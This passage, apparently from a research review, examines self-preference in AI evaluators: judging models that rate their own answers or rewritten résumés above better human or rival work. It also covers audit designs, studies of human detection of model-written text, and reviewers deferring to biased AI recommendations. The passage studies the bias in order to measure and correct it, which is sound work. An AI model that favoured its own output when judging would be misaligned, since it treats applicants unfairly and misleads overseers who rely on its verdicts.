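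For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the probability of voting for its own wrong answer was 54.1%. This is lower than the 86% above partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Their results table gives 20.0% after applying the baseline, which is the difference between 54.1% and the probability of voting for another model's wrong answer, about 34.1%. Nearly two-thirds of Qwen's apparent self-preference was therefore a general failure to recognise the correct answer, and the other 20 points were specific to its own work. The difference is statistically significant, but the table lists only 20 examples for this model, so its size is very uncertain.

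The baseline overturns the earlier conclusion about small models. Roytburg and colleagues reused Chen, Wang and colleagues' data, including the half-billion-parameter Qwen with the DBG score of nearly 42 points. This model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, so it was in effect choosing at random. Random choice gave its answers about half the votes, even though they were rarely better than those of a model more than a hundred times its size, and the DBG score counted the difference as bias.

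Only the larger models still show some self-preference after the correction. The table shows the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Votes for own wrong answer (%) | Votes for other models' wrong answers (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
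| 7 | 52.8 | 42.5 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 60.0 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| 72 | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

Size is not the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on the same test but −3.8 on the maths problems, which is further evidence that an audit on one task is a poor guide to a model's behaviour on another.

### How much bias is left

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the baseline added, covering 37,448 pairs. On average, judge error explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference and 10.4% remained. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. (The abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% survived the correction, but the body of the paper is clear that it is the part explained.)

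The 89.6% figure is also less precise than it sounds. It matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in the paper's main results, excluding the news summaries. In 16 of those 50 experiments, the evaluator was less likely to vote for its own losing answer than for another model's, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping these reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Individual models differ too much to use the average as a standard discount. For Qwen2.5-32B on general chatbot requests, the baseline removed less than half of the original figure.

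Two answers can also lose to the same opponent without being equally bad, which makes the results for news summaries hard to interpret. GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 47% to 49% of the time, and for the other models' losing summaries that replaced them 67% to 70% of the time. This could mean that GPT-4 was biased against itself, or that the replacements were better, since they came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. A bias against itself would contradict what Panickssery and colleagues had found with the same kind of material.

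Roytburg and colleagues checked this problem on the tests with right and wrong answers. They first allowed only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the evaluator, then only those from the two models closest to it in overall accuracy. Under either rule, the average excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. So the preference seems real, but its size depends on the choice of replacement.

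For open-ended tasks, the reference judgements again came from models. Roytburg and colleagues reused three judges from Chen, Wang and colleagues. These judges agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For news summaries, GPT-5 was the only reference judge. Roytburg and colleagues recommend using human judgements in future work. Most of the evaluators they tested were released in 2024 or earlier.

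Random error can't explain the largest effects in Ansari and colleagues' study of newer models, even though that study had no such baseline. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put each one at about 4.5 on average. That would raise a weak model's answers, so poor judgement could explain why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own a third of a place higher. But random ranking would hardly move GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, which had an average position of 4.3, and Sol placed them nearly three positions higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's answers were already close to the top, so random errors would have pushed them down. Consistent errors are still a possible explanation. A model that misremembers a drug dose may write the wrong figure and then approve it when judging, without preferring its own work as such.

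Which remedies work depends on whether the problem is error or self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that evaluators chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B on maths, the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and a related model trained to reason at length had a rate of 35%. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results when they measured the excess over their baseline. With reasoning, it fell from 23 points to 10 for Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge but rose from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B on maths. Reasoning may help an evaluator find the right answer without making it more even-handed when it fails to.

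### An audit for a résumé screener

A standard test for discrimination in hiring is the *correspondence audit*, which *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes as submitting résumés that are equivalent in every job-relevant respect but differ in a signal of, say, race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in their names. Authorship is harder to test this way because changing the author can alter every sentence of a résumé, and the new sentences may be better. An audit for self-preference therefore needs the following additional controls.

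| Step | What it rules out | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Build matched pairs from the same facts | Differences between candidates, and facts that only one version mentions | Résumés known to be written by people, and the exact model behind the screener |
| Fix the length, test both orders and repeat each call | Effects of length and position, and chance variation | The screener's real prompt and settings, and permission to run it many times |
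| Collect blind human verdicts | Real differences in quality | Reviewers who know the job and see the same documents and criteria as the screener |
| Swap in a second model's text | A preference for model-written text in general | A second writing model, and the same access to the screener |
| Repeat with a second evaluator | One model's text being more attractive to any evaluator | Another model running the same prompt |

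The human-written texts should predate chatbots or be written under observation, because otherwise the auditor is guessing who wrote them. The model should then rewrite each person's text without seeing the rest of the résumé, so that it can't add qualifications from elsewhere in it. The two versions should also be the same length, which asking the model for a certain length doesn't ensure. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for cover letters of 350 to 400 words, and the models' average lengths ranged from 288 to 370 words. An auditor therefore has to count the words and discard pairs whose lengths don't match.

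Testing both orders also shows how stable the verdicts are. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiments, three commercial models changed more than 45% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Scores can vary even when the input stays the same. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) ran every résumé through each screening model 20 times, even though it set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero.

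Human reviewers should not know who wrote each version or which one the screener chose. Several reviewers should judge each pair, since they will often disagree. The most useful pairs for the audit are those in which reviewers judge the human-written version better, because a fair screener should choose that version.

The auditor should also include some obviously unsuitable candidates, because a screener that chose at random would show no self-preference but would be useless. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for racial and gender bias and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

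**The second model's text.** This step applies the evaluator quality baseline to hiring. Take the résumés for which reviewers preferred the person's version to both the screener's own and a second model's, and calculate:

Self-preference = P(screener picks its own version over the person's) − P(screener picks the second model's version over the person's)

Suppose the screener wrongly picks its own version in 70% of these pairs and the second model's in 65%. Only the 5-point difference is specific to its own text. The 65% could reflect a preference for model-written text or plain bad judgement. If the screener picks the worse of two human-written versions only 20% of the time, with a similar difference in quality, then most of the 65% comes from a preference for model-written text. The baseline alone would not show this, because subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels out any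 advantage they share. That shared advantage may harm applicants who write unaided more than the screener's preference for its own text does.

The swap would also show whether Xu and colleagues' hiring result reflects self-preference or a general preference for model-written text. It would take little extra work, since they already have summaries of the same résumés from nine models. The general preference seems more likely, because their comparisons between models gave weak and inconsistent results.

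**The second evaluator.** Suppose instead the screener picks its own version in 70% of pairs and the second model's in 55%. The 15-point gap could still mean the second model writes less appealing text, in ways the reviewers missed. If the second model also prefers the first model's text by 15 points when it evaluates the pairs, the first model's text is probably more appealing. If the second model prefers its own text, self-preference is the better explanation. More evaluators make this comparison more reliable. Awuni and colleagues report that when every judge compares every pair of writers, researchers can correct for differences in quality without a reference judgement for each text.

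Pagan and colleagues have come closest to running this part of the audit on recent models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models then scored the letters. Each evaluator scored every letter four times with the CV and four times without it, and also scored the CVs alone, for 414,000 evaluations in total. The evaluators largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters, which means that much of what might look like self-preference was a ranking that the other evaluators shared.

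With both documents in view, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average on a ten-point scale. But the other evaluators also rated those applications above average, and allowing for this leaves about 0.13 points. The same calculation gives about 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These effects are small but can matter near a cut-off. In the least favourable combination of writing models, about two of the 25 strongest candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters. The study had no human-written letters and no human verdicts, so it cannot show how people who write unaided would fare.

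An auditor needs the screener's exact inputs because they can change how the models rank. When evaluators saw only the cover letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to which model had written it, but it was the least sensitive when they also saw the CV, and DeepSeek V3.2 became the most. An employer relying on an audit of letters alone would have been steered away from Gemini, even though it performed best under realistic conditions.

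An auditor who knows the name of a screening product but not which model it uses cannot generate the screener's "own" text, and so can test only for a preference for model-written text in general. Someone who submits matched applications through an employer's website can learn even less, because they see only invitations and rejections and can't run the same résumé through the screener 20 times.

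The result also no longer holds once the vendor changes the model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that building new sets of matched résumés after every update is too expensive for companies that update often. The auditor can, however, reuse the human-written résumés, the second model's versions and the reviewers' verdicts on them. The auditor then needs new text from the updated model, new human verdicts on that text, and another run of the screener.

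## Experiments on whether people can recognise model-written text

An auditor can build test résumés of known authorship, but a recruiter or paper reviewer works with whatever people submit. Without a record of authorship, they can notice that an evaluator model favours model-written text only if they can tell from reading that many of its highly ranked texts are model-written. Some people can recognise model-written text very well in full-length articles. There is much less evidence that anyone can do it with short résumé summaries like those in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

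### Practised and unpractised readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained each decision in a paragraph. Nobody told them which answers were right.

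The first round used 60 articles, with GPT-4o as the model. Four readers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the model's articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.03. Five readers who often used models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. These five then judged four more rounds, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. In the last round, o1-pro was instructed to avoid the signs that the readers said they looked for. Across all five rounds, the majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of 300.

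But a human reviewer usually works alone, and the individual results were less consistent. One of the five found only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, because this reader took contractions and informal wording as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. The practised readers knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the unpractised ones suspected any fancy word or neutral tone.

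Larger studies of ordinary readers mostly match the result for the unpractised group. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, summarises six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-presentations, probably the closest genre to a résumé summary. They were right 50–52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Academic reviewers may do no better. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction performed at about chance when judging the authorship of abstracts.

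*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human-written from machine-written news. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left few human texts for comparison, and none came from a model newer than GPT-4o. The published counts also conflict, since 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each would have made at least 5,270 judgements, but only 2,318 are reported. Accuracy reportedly fell after about 30 items in a row, which, if confirmed, is a concern for anyone who reads applications all day.

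Professional readers of applications seem to fall between the two groups. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at a US master's programme to judge up to 100 real essays each, half of them probably AI-generated. Given a random AI essay and a random human essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-generated about 70% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector, supplied the labels used to score the officers, so some of their apparent mistakes may be GPTZero's errors.

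Mistakes in recognising model-written text make a skewed evaluator harder to notice. Suppose a screener passes 60% of model-written applications and 40% of equally good human-written ones, with equal numbers of each. If a reviewer sorts the applications by apparent author and compares pass rates, each sorting mistake makes the two groups more alike, so the visible gap shrinks from the true 20 percentage points.

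| Readers | Model-written share of texts they call AI | Model-written share of texts they call human | Visible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised (Russell and colleagues) | 52% | 47% | 1 |
| Admissions officers (Isley and colleagues) | 68% | 30% | 8 |
| Practised (Russell and colleagues) | 97% | 7% | 18 |

The unpractised readers would see almost no gap, and the admissions officers would need hundreds of applications to tell an 8-point gap from chance. The calculation assumes that readers' mistakes are unrelated to the screener's verdicts and that readers would do as well on applications as on the texts in the experiments. Practised readers would probably do worse on résumés than on those texts.

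### What makes résumés harder

No published experiment seems to have tested whether recruiters can recognise model-written résumés. Researchers at the University of Michigan registered a field experiment on a related question, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, but the registry entry gives no results. The available evidence is self-reported. In a 2026 survey by the company Resume Genius, described by Manning in the trade magazine HRO Today, 80% of 1,000 US hiring managers said they could tell when AI had written a résumé. The unpractised readers in Russell and colleagues' study were also confident in their judgements.

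Personal statements for medical training posts are a closer match than news, but the studies are small. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, Menon, Solomon and colleagues (2025) had four surgeons and four lawyers rate five statements by ChatGPT and five by applicants from 2019. Both sets received similar ratings, including for how much the reader wanted to interview the writer. With ten texts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also collected ratings of quality, not guesses about authorship. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 80% of anaesthesia programme directors said they could not tell which statements came from AI.

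Résumé summaries are also much shorter than these statements. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out why that matters for software that scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Averages over few tokens vary a lot by chance, so human and model text overlap. The number of tokens a detector needs is

n = (1/ρ) × ((z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

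Here μ₁ − μ₀ is the average difference in score between model and human tokens, σ₀ and σ₁ are the spreads of the human and model scores, and ρ accounts for overlapping information in neighbouring tokens. The two z values depend on the acceptable rates of false alarms (α) and misses (β). If the difference between human and model text halves, the detector needs four times as much text. The simplest detector tested would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, to catch 80% of model text with a 5% false-alarm rate. On real passages of 50 tokens, about 40 words, three openly available detectors caught between 9% and 22% of model text at the same false-alarm rate.

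Trained commercial detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the detector Pangram made no errors on 192 human résumés and their model-written counterparts. It also remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words, where its competitors became unreliable. However, the résumés averaged about 800 words, and a model had written every word of each counterpart. Detecting a 50-word model-written summary pasted above an applicant's own work history is a different problem, because a human wrote most of the document.

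The style of résumés probably makes model-written ones harder for people to recognise. The practised readers in Russell and colleagues' study looked for predictable sentence patterns, perfect grammar and a lack of surprises, all of which career advisers have long encouraged in résumés. When these readers wrongly flagged a human article as model-written, it was often because the writer had used words like "delve" or "crucial". Their other clues, such as stilted quotations, don't appear in résumés.

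A reviewer would also need to recognise text that a person drafted and a model polished, since the screening models in Xu and colleagues' experiment favoured such text too. Russell and colleagues did not test their readers on it, and detection software gives inconsistent results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013–15 after light AI editing, GPTZero flagged 38%, and neither flagged any of the originals. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model had changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Both definitions are valid, so a reviewer who sees the word "human" on a report needs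 to know which one the software uses.

### Which model wrote it

To notice self-preference, a reviewer would have to distinguish text by the evaluator's own model from text by other models, which none of these experiments asked people to do. The reader who wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round had done better with GPT-4o, partly because they relied on overused words and did not know which ones Claude overuses. Skill at spotting one model's habits may therefore not carry over to another's, let alone allow a reader to name the model.

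Some of the newest models can name the company whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers and asked five models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and for 35% of those from the other eight developers' models. It was much worse at naming the exact model, and was right for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It also attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, possibly because their developers had trained them on Claude's output.

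These results overturn Bai and colleagues' finding that models could do little better than guess who wrote a text, at least for longer texts from the three largest developers. They also make it more plausible that a current evaluator could knowingly recognise its own developer's writing, although Desai and colleagues did not test whether recognition changes an evaluator's verdicts. Knowing which developer's model wrote a text may be enough for overseers to suspect bias, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured other models in their own family. But the texts were articles and stories, and some of the habits that identified the developers, such as quiet endings in Claude's stories and invented quotations in Gemini's news, have no room to appear in 50 words.

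### Detection software and the penalty for using AI

Good detectors now make very few errors on long texts that are entirely human or entirely model-written. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's developer, found that Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents and Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 500-word passages in June 2026. When a model imitated an author's style from five samples, much as a chatbot could do with a job candidate's old cover letters, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing.

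Different products can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI. Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 comparison of 13 detectors whose false-alarm rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100%, and note that several detectors tend to flag non-native English. Isley and colleagues found no such tendency when they used GPTZero on international applicants' writing. A deployer would therefore have to test its detector on its own applicants' writing from before 2022.

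In blind peer review, a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote an anonymous text may also give it enough information to identify the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference, although the organisers had never made the reviews public.

When an evaluator favours model-written text, the remedy is to correct the evaluator, but a reviewer who accurately detects the text may mark down the applicant instead. In Isley and colleagues' study, admissions officers gave lower scores to essays they suspected of being AI-generated, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI. The programme banned AI, so the officers had some reason to do this, but GPTZero classed nearly a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI as human. The penalty may also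 differ by gender. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) reports on a study in which people judged the same AI-made résumé more harshly when they thought a woman had used the AI.

A penalty of this kind doesn't cancel the evaluator's bias, because the two can affect different people. For example, the evaluator's preference for its own output might lead it to reject a plain résumé written without AI before the reviewer sees it. Another applicant who also wrote without AI, but in a formal style, might pass the screen and then lose points with the reviewer for seeming to have used it.

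Detectors are more useful for checking the evaluator. A deployer could run one on all the applications, accepted and rejected, and compare the share it flags in each group, without attaching the result to any applicant's file. If the error rates are known, the deployer can adjust for them:

True model-written share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, if the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a group with 45% of its applications flagged is about 53% model-written. A large difference between the accepted and rejected groups would be a reason to run the full audit, but it would not prove bias, since the model-written applications might be better.

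### When reviewers like the same writing

Reviewers may also prefer polished text, whether or not they recognise its source. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry study in which readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or an AI only 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. The people in Laurito and colleagues' experiment also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts.

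Employers also respond to better writing. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million people joining an online job market in 2021. A random half received software that pointed out errors and suggested clearer wording as they wrote their profiles. Employers hired this group 8% more often than the others and paid them 10% higher wages.

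The researchers wanted to know whether employers had been right to respond this way. If good writing is valuable mainly as a sign of ability, the software should have made weaker workers look stronger, and employers should have been disappointed. If it mainly helps employers understand what a person can do, they should have been just as satisfied. In the working paper for the same study, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) reported average ratings of 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for those who did not. The study could probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations among the extra people hired. So some of a screener's preference for clear prose may be justified. But this software edited what people had written, whereas the models in the résumé experiment composed new paragraphs.

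Generative tools may have changed what employers can infer from good writing. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the job site Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell further among experienced employers, who had presumably learned that a tailored letter now took little effort. Employers relied more on work histories. A screening model's preferences stay the same until someone changes the model or its instructions, so it could keep favouring polished letters after experienced recruiters have stopped.

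Recruiters who have not adjusted may prefer the same summaries as the model, and a deployer could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the verdicts are fair. Suppose a reviewer reads the applications without seeing the model's choices and agrees with 90% of those choices. The reviewer cannot have been deferring to the model, but both may have preferred the smoother paragraph. Xu and colleagues' blind annotators sometimes preferred the human-written summary, and those disagreements exposed the models' preference. If the annotators had fully shared that preference, the same test would not have detected it.

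To find out whether a shared preference is justified, an employer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose, such as work samples or its hires' later performance. Performance ratings like those in Wiles and colleagues' experiment exist only for people who got the job, so they can't show how well rejected applicants would have done.

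## Experiments on people who receive biased AI recommendations

Reviewers who would have chosen well on their own may change their minds after seeing an evaluator model's recommendation. No published experiment appears to have given reviewers recommendations from an evaluator that favoured its own text. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with recommendations that were wrong or were biased by race, sex or nationality.

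Some early work concerned risk scores in criminal courts. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) studied how people used an algorithm's predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and White defendants as low-risk. In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy under any of the conditions tested, and did not rely on it more when it performed better.

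### Screening résumés with a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested racial bias in résumé screening. They recruited US residents through Prolific and analysed 1,526 screening rounds by 528 people. The rounds covered 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him.

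ChatGPT wrote all the work histories. Forty people rated them, and for each job the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. The researchers indicated race through names and club memberships, such as being an officer of an Asian student union.

Participants chose three of four equally qualified candidates, two White and two from another racial group. Wilson and colleagues measured how often participants chose both White candidates. Each participant completed one round without recommendations, then three rounds, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations. The neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. The moderately biased version favoured either White candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a separate test. The severely biased version recommended both candidates from one group and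 none from the other.

The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates, in per cent. The AI figures for moderate bias are averages over the three racial comparisons.

| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, poorly paid jobs | People, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
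| Moderate, towards White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate, towards the other group | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Severe, towards the other group | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

People chose about evenly between the groups when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, with no statistically significant difference between those two conditions. With severe bias, they favoured the AI's preferred group in up to 90% of rounds. If people who ignored the AI chose at random, they would still match it half the time, so the 90% figure would mean that about 80% of people followed it.

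When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as very close adherence, but the experiment could easily have missed weaker adherence. For example, if a fifth of participants had ignored the AI, the expected figure for well-paid jobs would be 69% instead of 74%.

Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after screening. The test gauged how strongly they associated race with social status by measuring how quickly they sorted words and pictures. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, such as Black candidates for well-paid jobs, by up to 13%.

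The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The analysis also did not find that the effect depended on what the AI recommended. The test may therefore have changed people's preferences among candidates without making them more resistant to the AI.

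Doubting the AI did not reliably protect people either. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for well-paid jobs than when it recommended nobody. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. These comparisons are exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after using it. Sceptical people may resist a familiar kind of bias but miss an unfamiliar one. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

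### How far the result carries over

Apart from one unqualified candidate, the candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's recommendations without choosing someone weaker. They also earned the same fee whoever they chose, and a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected an obviously bad recommendation.

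However, self-preference also has the most influence in near-ties, as the choice model behind the DBG score implies. Reviewers are least likely to object in these cases, since both candidates look suitable. Wilson and colleagues' result may therefore apply quite well to close decisions, but much less well when the evaluator passes over a clearly stronger applicant.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, either adding numbers or deciding how much borrowed money to return. The professionals were not working under an employer's rules, and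 their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Some professionals worked without AI. Others received recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored sex and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed the two models at similar, fairly low rates. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model.

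This weak influence still changed whom the professionals favoured overall. Without AI, they favoured women, but with the generic model they favoured men and their choices also shifted against Italians. A deployer that checked only how often its reviewers disagreed with the AI would have found frequent disagreement and might have concluded that oversight was working.

The two experiments differ too much to show why one group followed the AI so much more closely. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the applicants differed in visible ways, accuracy affected pay, and the professionals knew that the generic model could discriminate. Still, the lower figure is a reason not to treat 90% as typical of human review.

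In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who suspects that a screening tool favours certain résumés may therefore do nothing unless the employer has made it clear that correcting the bias is part of the job.

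### Why self-preference should be harder to notice

Race was visible in the résumés that Wilson and colleagues used. In a severely biased round, participants could see on a single page that the AI had recommended both White candidates and neither of the others. They presumably also knew that racial discrimination is wrong, but most followed the AI anyway. When an AI evaluator favours its own output, authorship is usually hidden, so even a reviewer who looked for a pattern would find little evidence of it on the page.

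Wilson and colleagues' participants also showed little racial preference when they chose without AI, so the biased recommendations conflicted with their own choices. A recruiter who likes the same kind of writing that the evaluator favours does not face this conflict.

However, individual mistakes could be easier to correct. If an evaluator ranks a weak applicant above a strong one because of a well-worded summary, the rest of the résumé may reveal the mistake. The reviewer can then reverse the ranking without knowing why the evaluator got it wrong. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no such evidence because their candidates were equally good. Reviewers may therefore catch some of the worst results of self-preference, even though it should be harder than racial bias to notice as a pattern and to identify as the cause.

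But people may not be good at catching the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict US high-school students' scores on a maths test. For each student, participants saw nine facts and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it. All were paid more for accuracy and received no feedback during the task.

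Participants who could adjust the predictions did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse on average. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the predictions as given. They adjusted only 60% of the least accurate quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. They also made smaller adjustments to the least accurate predictions, changing them by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others.

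A likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model, so both made mistakes about atypical students. A recruiter who reads the same résumé as the evaluator has a similar problem. A work sample or reference that the evaluator did not use would give the recruiter an independent reason to disagree.

### Warnings and explanations

Warning reviewers that a system makes mistakes does not show them which recommendations are wrong. Sele and Chugunova told participants that the predictions were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but the participants still failed to focus on the largest errors.

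Gaudeul and colleagues gave a more specific warning. They told professionals who used the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to sex and nationality. These professionals followed their model as often as others followed the fair one. The warning was not enough to prevent discrimination, but everyone with the generic model received it, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed the model even more without it.

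Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a warning that appeared with each decision. Forty-eight people in the US decided whether to grant parole in 8 cases without AI, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart with this warning. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, against which ethnic group, and which facts contributed to the bias. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates by 27 points without AI, 17 with recommendations alone, and 11 with recommendations and charts.

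Most of that improvement could come from the increasing number of decisions. Suppose an unbiased person judges four Black and four White candidates and is right 60% of the time, about the average in the study. By chance alone, that person's accuracy will differ between the two groups by about 27 percentage points on average. The expected difference falls to about 19 points with 16 decisions and about 14 with 32. The study's results follow almost the same pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not significantly affect the results, but this calculation suggests that they could.

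The charts also had little effect on how often people followed the AI. Participants agreed with it 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the version with charts harder to use. Half of the recommendations were wrong, but they were balanced between ethnic groups, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation helps people resist biased advice.

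To make a similar chart for self-preference, the deployer would first have to audit the evaluator to measure how strongly it favours its own text. Even then, a recruiter who learned that the evaluator favoured GPT-5's writing would not know which applicants had used GPT-5.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another aid is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt in three criminal cases, based on witness statements. The supposed AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgement before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first.

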